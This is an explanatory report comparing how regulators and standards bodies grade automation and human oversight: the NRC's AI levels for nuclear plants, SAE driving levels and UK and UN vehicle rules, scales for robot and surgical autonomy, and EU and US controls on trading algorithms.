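The NRC's plan contains a second scale, for AI in commercial nuclear activities. The scale had four levels in the June 2022 draft, and the NRC added Level 0 in the final version.

| Level | Who decides | What the AI could affect |
|---|---|---|
| 0. AI not used | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| 1. Insight | A person, with help from a machine | Optimisation, operational guidance or business processes, but not plant safety, security or control |
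| 2. Collaboration | A person, who vets the AI's recommendations and carries them out | Plant safety, security and control |
| 3. Operation | A machine, under human supervision | Plant safety, security and control |
| 4. Fully autonomous | A machine, without human intervention | Plant safety, security and control |

The NRC calls these levels "notional" and says that the higher ones may need greater regulatory scrutiny. The plan also includes the standard notice that NUREG reports contain no legally binding requirements.

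A person makes the decisions at both Level 1 and Level 2. The two levels differ in whether the AI's output could affect the safety, security or control of the plant. It could at every level from Level 2 up, and those levels differ in how authority is divided between the person and the AI.

Some systems meet a level's test for authority but not its test for effect on the reactor. An unsupervised program that orders office supplies for a power station has enough authority for Level 4, but Level 4 systems must also be able to affect the reactor, and this one can't. It probably belongs at Level 1, which includes "business process automation", although the NRC describes that level as human decision-making. A program that only suggests a pump setting to an operator is at Level 2, even though it has less authority than the ordering program. EASA avoids this problem by grading authority and criticality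 separately.

The safety test is also open to interpretation. Bradley Fox of the software company NuclearN.ai raised this at a public meeting in August 2022, and the NRC replied in its *Fiscal Years 2023-2027 Draft Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan Comment Resolution Matrix*. Fox said that during his years in engineering, inspectors had read the word "could" in very different ways. His company already had a product running that it considered Level 1. He said someone could in theory argue that many systems affect safety, including search tools and the AI used in plants' corrective action programmes, which track faults and their repair. For example, if a search tool misses an old report about a cracked pipe, an engineer may approve the pipe for another year.

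The NRC agreed that clear guidance would help but kept the wording. It said it could not yet tell which applications would need approval, so it had emphasised the potential to affect safety. This is reasonable for a planning document, but it would be hard to apply as a boundary in a binding rule, because almost any information an engineer reads could affect safety in some way. An assessor would have to decide how indirect an effect could be and still count.

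Westinghouse was considering using AI to design or improve products, which it would then test by the usual methods. Brian Golchert of Westinghouse asked whether the NRC would need to see the AI if the product passed. EASA's approach to software tools suggests that it might not, provided the tests independently verify everything that matters. The NRC clarified that its plan covers AI used in design as well as in operation, but left Golchert's question for a future framework.

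Ross Moore of the reactor company Oklo objected that Level 4 seemed to blend automation with AI, since an ordinary automated process can also run without human intervention. The NRC replied that Level 4 refers only to AI. A conventional protection system therefore doesn't reach Level 4, however independently it acts. The definition of Level 0 makes this explicit, but it also means that a reactor with extensive conventional automation gets the same grade as one with none.

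### Who keeps the reactor safe when the automation fails?

Developers of small reactors want a scale that includes higher levels of automation. Agarwal (2023), in *Achieving a Level of Autonomy for Autonomous Operation of Microreactors*, argues that the NUREG-0700 levels reflect design principles that implicitly limit automation. This limit matters most for reactors in remote places, where a full crew on site could make the power too expensive. Agarwal proposes six levels instead, from a scale that he, Alberti and colleagues published the same year.

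Choi and Kim trace the idea behind that scale to the standard levels for driving automation. They describe one step on the driving scale as a "tipping point", where responsibility for the fallback passes from the person to the system. The fallback is whatever brings a system to a safe state when it fails or leaves the conditions it was approved for. Alberti and colleagues adapted the driving levels to reactors and placed a tipping point between Levels 3 and 4.

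The point where the system becomes its own fallback is a sensible place for the decisive change, because it changes what the owner has to prove. While a person is the fallback, the plan for a failure can end with the operator taking over, and the owner must show that a qualified operator will be present and ready. When the system is its own fallback, the owner must show before startup that it can reach a safe state alone. Operation by consent and operation by exception differ less in this respect, since an operator is present in both.

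The same level number can mean different things on different scales. Choi and Kim, like Alberti and colleagues, put a tipping point between Levels 3 and 4, but Choi and Kim's is where a computerised procedure can first operate equipment. Up to Level 3, the software displays the steps, checks the plant's readings and recommends a branch, but the operator does everything by hand. From Level 4, the software can also carry out the steps when the operator presses "Execute", which corresponds to the start of operation by consent in NUREG-0700. Alberti and colleagues put computer-based procedures low on their scale, at a level called Operator Assistance, so the two tipping points concern different amounts of automation.

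*Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) builds on both NUREG-0700 and Alberti's work. At its Level 3, the human is always the fallback. At Level 4, the machine is in control, but a person supervises it constantly and intervenes in an emergency or when the machine prompts them to, so that person is still partly the fallback. The paper concentrates on the transfer of control between human and machine. It cites a 2010 incident at Arkansas Nuclear One in which a control rod's transfer from automatic to manual control was incomplete, and reactor power rose excessively within about 40 seconds.

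Some small reactors may fall back on passive safety systems rather than on a person or a computer. *Human Factors Considerations for Automating Microreactors* (Fleming, Nyre-Yu and Luxat, 2020) describes these systems as relying on the laws of nature, the properties of materials and stored energy. A microreactor that has them should need little intervention from people or automation to stay safe, so any intervention may serve only as a second check. Choi and Kim report similar claims for larger designs. NuScale's safety case requires no operator or computer action, electrical power or added water, and the heat-removal system of the Korean SMART reactor works for 72 hours without corrective action by operators.

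Passive safety weakens the case for automation as well as for a large crew. An operator with three days to respond has time to read a recommendation, question it and reject it. Choi and Kim therefore suggest that small reactors can keep lower levels of automation for emergencies, when operators should retain authority, and use higher levels for long stretches of routine work, when attention fades.

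### What the law requires of operators

The NRC's older regulations do not use these levels. Under Parts 50 and 55, anyone who operates a reactor's controls must hold an individual licence, which the NRC grants after a written examination and an operating test. Part 50's staffing table requires two senior operators and two operators on each shift at a site with one operating reactor. While the reactor runs, a senior operator must be in the control room and a licensed person must be at the controls.

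The table sets the crew size by how many reactors and control rooms a site has and how many of the reactors are running, so an inspector can check compliance by counting. But a reactor that starts up automatically with its operators' consent needs the same crew as one they start by hand. The table also covers only sites with up to three reactors. NuScale plans to run up to twelve from one control room, and it obtained NRC approval to do so with three operators.

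Part 53, an alternative set of licensing rules for new commercial reactors, came into force on 29 April 2026. It creates a class of plant, the self-reliant-mitigation facility, that can deal with accidents without relying on its operators. The table paraphrases the main qualifying criteria from the NRC's proposed rule of October 2024 and shows how far each is a measurable property of the plant.

| Criterion | Can an assessor measure it? |
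|---|---|
| The plant meets the safety criteria for the accidents in its licensing analysis without any credit for human action | Largely. The analysis produces radiation doses to compare with limits, but someone has to judge which accidents to analyse and whether the models are sound |
| Credible human errors cannot disable the features that keep the plant safe | Partly. An assessor can check whether a switch in the control room turns off a cooling system, but has to judge which errors are credible |
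| The plant has adequate defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection, without relying on human action | Only to a limited extent. An assessor can count the layers but has to judge whether they are independent and whether they are enough |

All the criteria concern the plant, and none mentions AI or a level of automation. A plant that operators start entirely by hand could qualify if it would survive every analyzed accident with the control room empty, while a highly automated plant could fail because one rare accident requires somebody to open a valve. This is the fallback test again, but either the plant's physical design or its software can satisfy it.

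A plant that qualifies as a self-reliant-mitigation facility can use generally licensed operators, who don't each apply to the NRC for a licence, to supervise the reactor. Under the proposal, the plant's owner trains and examines them through an NRC-approved programme, and they hold a general licence as long as they meet its conditions. Plants that depend on human action to control an accident still need operators whom the NRC licenses individually.

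Part 53 also provides for remote operation. Under the 2024 proposal, remote operators must be able to receive data from the plant, shut the reactor down immediately, send staff to the site and carry out their part of the emergency plan. An inspector can test most of these abilities directly, for instance by asking the operator to trip the reactor during a drill. Operators must be able to shut the reactor down even though the plant has qualified by showing that it doesn't need anyone to do so in an accident. This is a sensible precaution because the safety analysis may have missed something.

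A remote connection creates a risk because an intruder could use it too. *Proposed operation levels for remotely operated nuclear reactors* therefore grades remote operation by how much access it gives to the reactor's structures, systems and components, and ties security requirements to each grade. On such a scale, a link that only carries readings out of the plant would rank below one that can move control rods. This is close to a scale of action rights, because it depends on what the connection permits, not how capable the software is. Idaho National Laboratory's *Proposed Classifications of Remote Operations for Nuclear Reactors* gives no example designs for its Classes 4 and 5, which it judges likely to be infeasible. It also finds that autonomous operation will probably not change a plant's existing security duties if all the supporting equipment is on the reactor site.

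### The NRC's AI work since 2023

The NRC formed a working group on the attributes of AI in May 2023, the month it published the final plan. In slides for a public meeting, the NRC used the notional levels to start a discussion of which attributes might matter to regulators at each level. An AI system's authority is only one of these attributes. In a public comment on the draft plan, Edward Chen had pointed out that a reactor's physics changes as its fuel ages, so a model trained on data from early in the plant's life may become less accurate. The NRC did not accept that this always happens to a model that stops learning, but it added data drift and model maintenance to its list of considerations. A Level 2 system can lose accuracy this way without its level changing, and the person who vets its recommendations may not notice.

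Flanders, the NRC's chief AI officer, wrote the agency's next AI plan, the *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*. It deals mainly with the agency's own use of AI for work such as reviewing licence applications and preparing inspections, and it includes no levels of autonomy for nuclear plants.

The NRC held a public workshop on AI at its headquarters on 15 September 2026. According to its page *Super Intelligence* (2026), the workshop covered the agency's internal uses of AI and its progress on regulatory and technical considerations for AI across the nuclear sector. The page lists no new rule or guidance on AI in reactors among the agency's accomplishments. Its title comes from an executive order of 29 September 2026, under which the NRC is replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications. The NRC explains that both terms refer to the same technologies,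 so the new term also covers Level 1 tools for business processes.

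## How are robots and self-driving vehicles graded?

SAE J3016, the driving scale that Alberti and colleagues adapted for reactors, has six levels, from 0 to 5. The current edition is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE International, an association of engineers, wrote the scale as a shared vocabulary and attached no requirements to the levels, but lawmakers have since used them to decide which cars need a permit. Researchers have built separate scales for other robots, including one for surgical robots.

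### The tests behind the driving levels

SAE's levels divide up what it calls the dynamic driving task, which covers steering, controlling speed, watching for hazards and other road users, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The task excludes choosing the destination and time of travel. The level depends on how much of the task the system performs, who performs the fallback, and whether the system is limited to an operational domain.

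| Level | Name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who performs the fallback | Operational domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person who is ready to take over | Limited |
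| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, is at Level 1. If the car steers to stay in its lane at the same time, it is at Level 2. At Level 3 the system takes over watching the road, and at Level 4 it takes over the fallback as well. Level 5 differs from Level 4 only in its domain, which is unlimited, although a Level 5 car may stop for a flood or a white-out that no ordinary driver could manage.

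The system must do its part of the task on a sustained basis. SAE therefore leaves out automatic emergency braking, which acts for a moment and doesn't change the driver's role. SAE excludes lane-keeping assistance for the same reason, but *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026), a review of the scale and its critics, puts it at Level 1. The review describes a system that keeps the car centred, which would count if it did so continuously. SAE and the review probably differ only on what "lane-keeping assistance" covers, but someone classifying a car from its brochure could easily get it wrong.

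SAE grades each feature of a car separately. One car might have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking, and its level at any moment is that of the feature in use. EASA would give a system with several functions the highest grade among them. SAE's approach suits a driver, who needs to know what to do now, and EASA's suits an authority that has to approve the whole product.

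A higher number doesn't mean a more advanced machine either. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, and SAE notes that a Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather faces a much harder technical problem. SAE therefore describes the levels as nominal, meaning they name categories without ranking them. Kim and colleagues find that people rank them anyway, as one might expect with categories numbered from 0 to 5. They suggest grading the system's capabilities and domain separately from the person's responsibilities.

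### A motorway journey at Levels 2, 3 and 4

Suppose three people make the same half-hour motorway journey, each in a car with a feature at a different level. All three drive onto the motorway manually and switch the feature on after two minutes. None of the features can handle roadworks. The table shows each person's role in each part of the journey, based on SAE's descriptions.

| Minute | Event | Duty at Level 2 | Duty at Level 3 | Duty at Level 4 |
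|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Joining the motorway | Drive | Drive | Drive |
| 2–11 | Ordinary traffic | Watch the road and the system all the time | Stay ready to take over, but no need to watch | None |
| 11 | A van cuts in | Notice it, and brake if the car doesn't | None, unless the car asks | None |
| 11–18 | Ordinary traffic | Watch as before | Stay ready | None |
| 18 | A suspension part begins to fail, and the car gives no warning | Notice and take over | Notice the obvious change in the ride and take over | None |
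| 24 | Roadworks ahead (if the journey is still going) | Notice them and take over | Take over when the car asks | None, though the car may offer the person the wheel |
| 29 | The exit | Take over and leave the motorway | Take over when the car asks | Take over to complete the journey, or let the car stop safely |

The row on the failed suspension part is the least intuitive, because a Level 3 user doesn't have to supervise the system, but SAE still expects them to respond to evident vehicle failures that trigger no request to intervene. Someone watching a film has to notice that the car feels wrong. At Level 4 the user could be asleep, because the system has to handle the failure.

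The difficult part of Level 3 is the handover to the driver. SAE expects the system to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after it asks the driver to take over, which is too vague for a rule. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is more exact. It comes from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum where many countries agree on common vehicle rules. The regulation covers automated lane-keeping on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The system's maximum speed was originally 60 km/h and is now 130 km/h.

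Before any handover, the car must check that the driver is available. The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened, and the car must detect at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the previous 30 seconds. If it can't detect them, it warns the driver and must ask them to take over after at most 15 seconds of warning. So under the regulation a driver may be able to read but cannot sleep, though national traffic law may be stricter about reading.

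At the roadworks, the car issues what the regulation calls a transition demand. The table shows what happens if the driver ignores it.

| Time after the demand | What the car does | What the driver must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Keeps driving, warns the driver and suspends anything unrelated to driving on its built-in screens | Look up and take control |
| By 4 seconds | Escalates the warning | Take control |
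| From 10 seconds | May begin a minimum risk manoeuvre, slowing down with its hazard lights on | Take control if still able to |
| About 19 seconds, at 130 km/h | Comes to rest, if it began braking at 10 seconds and slowed by 4 metres per second every second | Nothing further under the handover procedure |

At 130 km/h the car covers about 360 metres in the first ten seconds and another 160 or so while braking. To give the driver the full ten seconds and still stop in time, it therefore has to recognise the roadworks from more than half a kilometre away or slow down beforehand. For an event known in advance, such as the exit, the regulation requires the car to issue the demand early enough that it can still stop before reaching the event. After a severe failure, the car can begin the manoeuvre without waiting ten seconds.

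The regulation thus gives the driver more protection than Level 3 alone. SAE allows a Level 3 feature to stop the car safely in some circumstances but doesn't require it to do so in all. SAE also classifies stops that may look the same to a bystander differently, depending on whether the maker expected a person to respond. When a Level 3 driver ignores a request to take over and the car halts in its lane, SAE calls this a failure mitigation strategy and doesn't count it as the fallback. A Level 4 car that halts in its lane after a fault may have completed its fallback.

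### The manufacturer's intention

SAE states that manufacturers assign the levels and nobody measures them. The level records what the manufacturer designed the feature to do and what role the instructions give the user. SAE therefore still classes a Level 3 driver who falls asleep as the person ready to take over, and a Level 5 car stays at Level 5 even if it meets one road it cannot handle.

A car can therefore perform the entire driving task and still be at Level 2. A feature is at Level 2 if its maker designs it for use under supervision and tells the driver to watch the road, even if the car crosses a continent without the driver touching anything. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, tells readers that if they're expected to pay attention, they're still driving.

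SAE relies on the maker's intent mainly because, it says, no complete set of tests could establish a feature's level conclusively. An inspector could tell consent from exception in the valve controller at the start by leaving one prompt unanswered, but a similar test can't tell Level 3 from Level 4. If the inspector ignores a takeover request and the car parks itself safely on the hard shoulder, it may be a Level 4 car, or a Level 3 car that happened to find a hard shoulder. Only the maker knows what the car is meant to do when there isn't one. *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety*, a report by an industry research consortium, likewise concluded that correct classification requires the manufacturer's description of proper use.

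SAE also wants the standard to stay general. The interviewee in SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) compared it to a constitution, under which other SAE groups could write more detailed definitions. On this view, a lawmaker who turns the levels into a licensing test is using them for a purpose they weren't designed for.

Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, agrees and draws a harsher conclusion. In his 2021 blog post *Regulating Automated Vehicles with Human Drivers*, he accused the industry of promoting J3016 as a basis for safety regulation although it is explicitly not a safety standard. He also criticized the "Level 2 loophole". Many US state laws on autonomous vehicles cover only Levels 3 to 5, so a company can avoid them by putting a person in the car and calling the system Level 2.

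Koopman, in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, says that the difference between Levels 2 and 4 is essentially "in the mind of the manufacturer". To a bystander, a Level 4 prototype with a safety driver looks the same as an advanced Level 2 car with its owner at the wheel. The label also affects who is blamed for a crash, because people often presume that the supervisor of a Level 2 car is responsible. He thinks this is unfair to drivers, because people watch less carefully as automation improves. He also describes a possible robotaxi with no controls inside, whose maker claims Level 2 status because a remote employee is watching it, perhaps along with nine other vehicles.

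Under SAE's standard, a feature designed for Level 4 remains at Level 4 during road tests, even though a test driver has to supervise it. A company that calls its robotaxi prototype Level 2 because an employee sits at the wheel is therefore misusing the standard. This is hard to prove, because a regulator would need design documents, test plans or statements to investors that show what the company was trying to build. A company that sells a supervised product now but hopes to drop the supervision later can also truthfully claim both intentions.

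Koopman proposes that regulators stop relying on the claimed level for the most capable cars. He would apply autonomous-vehicle rules to any Level 2 feature that people could easily confuse with Level 4, and to any vehicle with a remote connection that can control its motion directly or indirectly. The second criterion is much easier to check. The first replaces the maker's intention with the regulator's judgement of which features are easily confused, which is probably an improvement but will still produce arguments.

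### How the law settles the question

California law defines autonomous technology by its capability to drive without a person's active physical control or monitoring, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles ties its permit rules to SAE Levels 3 to 5. In December 2016, Uber put self-driving Volvos on the streets of San Francisco without a test permit. It argued that the cars weren't autonomous, and so didn't need a permit, because a person had to monitor them. The department disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars within about a week.

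Tesla told the department in 2020 that the city-streets feature in its production cars was at Level 2, and its customers have used the feature without an autonomous-vehicle permit. Other makers have followed with similar products. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Mercedes-Benz is introducing point-to-point driving in selected California cities in December 2026. Mercedes calls it an advanced driver-assistance system, so the driver has to supervise the whole trip.

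The federal road-safety regulator can investigate defects in cars at any level, including Level 2. According to *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, in March 2026 it escalated an inquiry into how Tesla's Full Self-Driving behaves in poor visibility. Unlike a permit, which is required in advance, a defect investigation usually starts after something has gone wrong.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 doesn't use SAE's numbers. A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if its maker designed or adapted it intending a feature to let it travel autonomously, and if it can do so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The maker must show that the vehicle is capable of this, and the government then decides whether to authorise it.

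The Act divides authorised features into two classes. Some need a "user-in-charge", who must be in a position to take control and respond to a transition demand. While the feature is driving, this person has immunity from many driving offences. Other features need no user-in-charge, and a licensed operator takes on duties for the journey instead. The Act thus sets out who is legally to blame while a Level 3 driver looks away, which SAE's levels cannot do.

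The UK test does more to stop makers from overstating a car's autonomy than from understating it. The Act makes it an offence to market an unauthorised car as self-driving, but a maker that tells its customers to supervise the car doesn't need to seek authorisation, however capable the car is. The customer is still legally the driver, with all the driver's liability. In 2025 the government said it expected to implement the Act in full in the second half of 2027, with some pilot passenger services before then.

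The UN rules give makers less reason to claim Level 2, because supervised systems also need vehicle approval. UNECE's *Proposal for a new UN Regulation on uniform provisions concerning the approval* (2024) set out requirements for "driver control assistance systems", which became UN Regulation 171. Koopman notes that the rules for supervised systems are still quite different from those for Levels 3 to 5. A maker could therefore still prefer to claim Level 2.

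UNECE adopted a broader rule for driving without supervision on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The earlier rule, Regulation 157, dealt only with lane-keeping on certain roads. The new one, Regulation 185, requires makers to run a safety management system and present a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles, according to the database GlobalAutoRegs.

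The table compares the three approaches as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rules | What makes a system self-driving | What applies to a supervised car | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | It can drive without a person's active control or monitoring; permit rules refer to SAE Levels 3 to 5 | General vehicle law, including limits on misleading names | In force |
| UK Act | The maker intends it to travel without control or monitoring by a person, it can do so safely and legally, and the government authorises it | General vehicle and driving law | Passed in May 2024, with full implementation planned for late 2027 |
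| UN regulations | It performs the whole driving task while active | Separate approval under Regulation 171 | Regulations 157 and 171 in force; Regulation 185 adopted but not yet in force |

The United Nations (2026) notified countries of Regulation 185 on 30 July, and they have six months to object. The regulation won't bind countries that object or choose not to apply it.

### Robots that sense, plan and act

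Robots can have more varied tasks than cars, whose task is fairly uniform: a robot may fetch medicine, weld a hull or inspect a sewer. In *Toward a Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human–Robot Interaction*, Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014) therefore begin with the task, divide it into sensing, planning and acting, and ask how much of each the robot does without outside control. These three parts are close to the four functions of Parasuraman and colleagues, but sensing largely combines acquiring and analysing information.

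Their scale has ten levels. The table applies them to a hospital robot that carries medicine to a ward.

| Level, from lowest to highest | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Manual | Carries the medicine |
| Teleoperation | Steers the robot by remote control, and may ask it to help with a step such as gripping |
| Assisted teleoperation | Steers, while the robot swerves to avoid obstacles |
| Batch processing | Plans the route, which the robot then follows |
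| Decision support | Chooses a route from plans that both have developed |
| Shared control with human initiative | Monitors the robot's progress and steps in with a new plan if it struggles |
| Shared control with robot initiative | Helps when the robot asks |
| Executive control | Names the ward and leaves the rest to the robot |
| Supervisory control | Monitors the robot continuously and can override it |
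| Full autonomy | Nothing |

Two of the ten levels share the same division of sensing, planning and acting. Under both kinds of shared control, the robot can do all three and the person can contribute to the plan. The levels differ in whether the person or the robot has to detect that the robot needs help. If the robot gets stuck behind a trolley, a person has to spot the problem under human initiative, whereas the robot calls for help under robot initiative. An inspector could test this by blocking the corridor and waiting to see whether the robot calls, although a robot that calls about a trolley may not detect that it's carrying the wrong medicine.

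A higher level also doesn't always mean less work for people. Supervisory control is the second-highest level, but the person has to watch all the time. Two levels lower, under robot initiative, the person could do other work until the robot called. A hospital that assigned fewer people to robots at higher levels would leave some robots without the supervision they need.

Beer and colleagues meant the scale to help designers and researchers think about how people and robots interact. This isn't a fault for that purpose, but it would be if a regulator used the numbers. SAE's levels are more useful for regulation because they specify the person's role, even though the maker chooses it.

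### Surgical robots

Surgery has a scale that looks like SAE's and works differently. Yang, Cambias, Cleary and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed six levels.

| Level | Name | What the robot does | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | Follows the surgeon's movements, perhaps scaling them down | Controls every movement |
| 1 | Robot assistance | Guides or restricts movement, for example by resisting a cut outside a set area | Keeps continuous control |
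| 2 | Task autonomy | Performs a specific task, such as a row of stitches | Says where the stitches go, starts the task and monitors it |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Generates ways to do the task, then carries one out without close oversight | Selects or approves the plan |
| 4 | High autonomy | Makes medical decisions | Supervises, as with a trainee |
| 5 | Full autonomy | Performs the whole operation | Nothing |

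A surgical robot moves from Level 1 to Level 2 when the surgeon's control changes from continuous to discrete. At Level 1 the surgeon's hands guide the tool throughout, while at Level 2 the surgeon starts a task and can stop it, a difference an assessor can observe fairly easily. The difference between Level 2 and Level 3 is who devised the plan, which is harder to establish if the surgeon marks two points and the software works out every stitch between them.

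Level 3 is called "conditional autonomy" for surgical robots and "conditional driving automation" in SAE's levels for vehicles. Neither requires the person to watch closely, but the person's role differs. The driver must be ready to take over when prompted, while the surgeon selects or approves a plan beforehand and the robot can then perform the task. The surgical level is closer to operation by consent, since one approval covers a whole task.

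Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) used a version of this scale in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, a systematic review of robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023. They assigned a level to each of the 49 robots they found. Most were at Level 1, and a few reached Level 3, the highest level assigned. The FDA recognised only two of the 49 as having machine-learning functions, though manufacturers claimed such functions for more of them in marketing.

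The FDA classifies devices by risk and intended use, so clearance doesn't depend on a robot's level of autonomy. Many devices reach the market after their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. A Level 1 robot that guides a drill near the spinal cord could therefore need more evidence than a Level 2 robot that does something less dangerous. EASA similarly uses criticality, but adds a second grade for authority. The review is good evidence of what reached the US market, but it doesn't show that the FDA would accept or reject a robot because of its autonomy.

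Yang and colleagues expected trouble at the highest levels for a different reason. The FDA regulates medical devices but not the practice of medicine, and a robot at Level 5, or possibly Level 4, would be a device that practises medicine. Someone would have to decide whether it needed approval as a device, a licence as a doctor, or some combination.

### Watching, waiting and doing nothing

The scales are easier to compare by what a person must be ready to do.

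| Duty | Cars | General robots (examples) | Surgical robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the work or watch continuously | Levels 0 to 2 | Teleoperation, supervisory control | Levels 0 to 2 |
| Approve plans or supervise decisions | No separate level | Decision support | Levels 3 and 4 |
| Take over or help on request | Level 3 | Shared control with robot initiative | No separate level |
| Nothing | Levels 4 and 5 | Full autonomy | Level 5 |

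Of the three fields, only driving has a numbered level, Level 3, defined by a human waiting for a request to take over, and it has been studied extensively. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) cites a review that collected 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over at this level. Such a level is less useful in surgery while a surgeon is already standing by the patient. If no surgeon is there, the patient can't safely wait for one to be found, as a car can wait on the hard shoulder.

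Passengers in a Level 4 robotaxi have no duties, but other people do. SAE expects a driver or dispatcher to verify that the vehicle is ready for use before it sets off, and remote staff may advise it during the trip. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) puts the leading company at more than 400,000 trips a week.

The role of those remote staff can change the car's level, though a passenger would have no way of telling. If they only help a stopped car find a way round a blocked street, the car can be at Level 4. If the car sometimes depends on one of them to perform the fallback, SAE puts it at Level 3, even with nobody in the driver's seat.

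## How does finance supervise automated decisions without numbered levels?

Financial regulators attach duties to the service a firm offers and to the orders it sends, and they require the firm to set limits in advance. Many of these duties are the same whether a person or a program does the work. Because regulators don't grade the system itself, they mostly avoid questions like whether a robotaxi counts as Level 3 or Level 4, which can depend on what its maker expects a remote employee to do.

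### Who decides and who places the order

EU and UK rules divide investment services by how much the client leaves to the firm. The table shows the three main kinds, using the example of a client who might put 10,000 euros into a bond fund.

| Service | Who decides to buy | Who places the order | What the firm must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution-only | The client | The firm, on the client's instruction | For simple products, nothing about whether the fund suits the client |
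| Advised | The client, after the firm recommends the fund | The firm, once the client agrees | That the recommendation suits the client's aims, finances and tolerance for loss |
| Discretionary | The firm, within a mandate the client has signed | The firm | That its decisions suit the client in the same respects |

The firm places the order in every case, so the services differ in who has the authority to decide. In an advised service, the firm acts only with the client's consent, as at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's list. Discretionary service is closer to level 7, since the firm buys the fund and tells the client afterwards. The firm's duty of care grows as the client gives up decisions. An execution-only firm has to ask about the client's knowledge and experience only if the product is complex.

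The distinction between giving advice and managing a portfolio is older than the software that now does much of this work, and it applies to software with little change. An app that recommends a fund and waits for the client to tap "buy" is giving advice. If it switches funds without the client's approval, it is managing the client's portfolio, and the firm behind it needs permission for that service. A regulator can usually tell which service the app provides from the client agreement and the app's settings.

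Standing instructions are harder to classify, because someone has to judge how much choice an instruction can leave open before the service becomes discretionary. "Buy 200 euros of this fund every month" is execution-only because it leaves nothing to decide, but "Keep 60 per cent of my money in shares" lets the app choose which funds to sell and when.

In the US, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that regulates brokers, requires a customer's written authorisation before a broker uses discretion in the customer's account. Brokers don't need this authorisation if the customer has specified the security and the amount and left only the price or the time to them. That permission normally lapses at the end of the day. A broker told to buy 500 shares of a named company can wait for a better price until the market closes, but can't pick a different company.

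### Controls on trading algorithms

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) makes the same distinction between investment decision algorithms, which choose what to buy or sell, and order execution algorithms, which send the orders once that choice has been made. It exempts decision algorithms from testing if a person executes their orders by hand, but requires tests for all other algorithms, including those that only carry out a trader's choices.

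EASA does nearly the opposite at its Level 1, where automatic action doesn't affect the classification. The difference makes sense because the Commission bases its testing requirements on an algorithm's potential effect on the market, and a large number of mistaken orders disrupts trading no matter who chose the shares.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its main control, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. The rule covers brokers with direct access to an exchange, whether they trade their own money or their customers', and applies to both manual and algorithmic orders. The table compares it with the EU regulation.

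| | US Rule 15c3-5 | EU Regulation 2017/589 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed before trading | Credit and capital thresholds, limits on the price and size of orders, blocks on duplicate orders and restricted securities, and a list of who may use the system | Tests, approval of the algorithm by a designated person, and limits on prices, order sizes, positions, messages and the number of markets |
| Watched during trading | Executed trades, which the system reports immediately to surveillance staff | All algorithmic trading, with alerts within five seconds of a problem |
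| Who or what may stop it | Automatic blocks that the broker controls; the rule prescribes no separate emergency switch | Automatic blocks, and staff who can cancel any or all unexecuted orders at once |
| Reviewed afterwards | The broker's controls, at least once a year, with a certificate from the chief executive | The firm's algorithms and controls, in a yearly self-assessment that internal audit checks and senior management approves |

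Neither regime expects a person to approve each order. Under the EU regulation, a person approves the algorithm before it goes into use and again before any substantial update. After that, the algorithm may trade within its limits. If a limit blocks an order that the firm still wants to send, the risk managers must verify it and a designated individual must authorise it. The regulation allows this only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances.

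EU rules require a firm to limit how many times in a row a trading strategy can run. When the strategy reaches the limit, which the firm chooses, the system shuts itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. If the limit is 100, the system acts without approval for the first 100 runs and needs a person's consent for the next one.

The trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk control function that doesn't report to the trader must both watch the trading in real time. The risk control function is there to challenge the trader, who may be slow to stop a strategy that has been making money. Staff must also be able to cancel orders across every market the firm is connected to, which the regulation calls "kill functionality". This works only on unfilled orders, so the firm still owns any shares the algorithm has already bought.

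The regulation also requires the firm to stress-test its systems once a year at twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. This is a useful test of capacity, but the firm learns little from it about what happens when the system sends the wrong messages.

Both regimes also specify who controls the limits. The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) requires them to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with narrow exceptions. Otherwise, a customer who trades through the broker's connection could raise their own limit during a losing day. In the EU, too, only the firm that provides the connection may change the limits, though it may use another company's software to enforce them.

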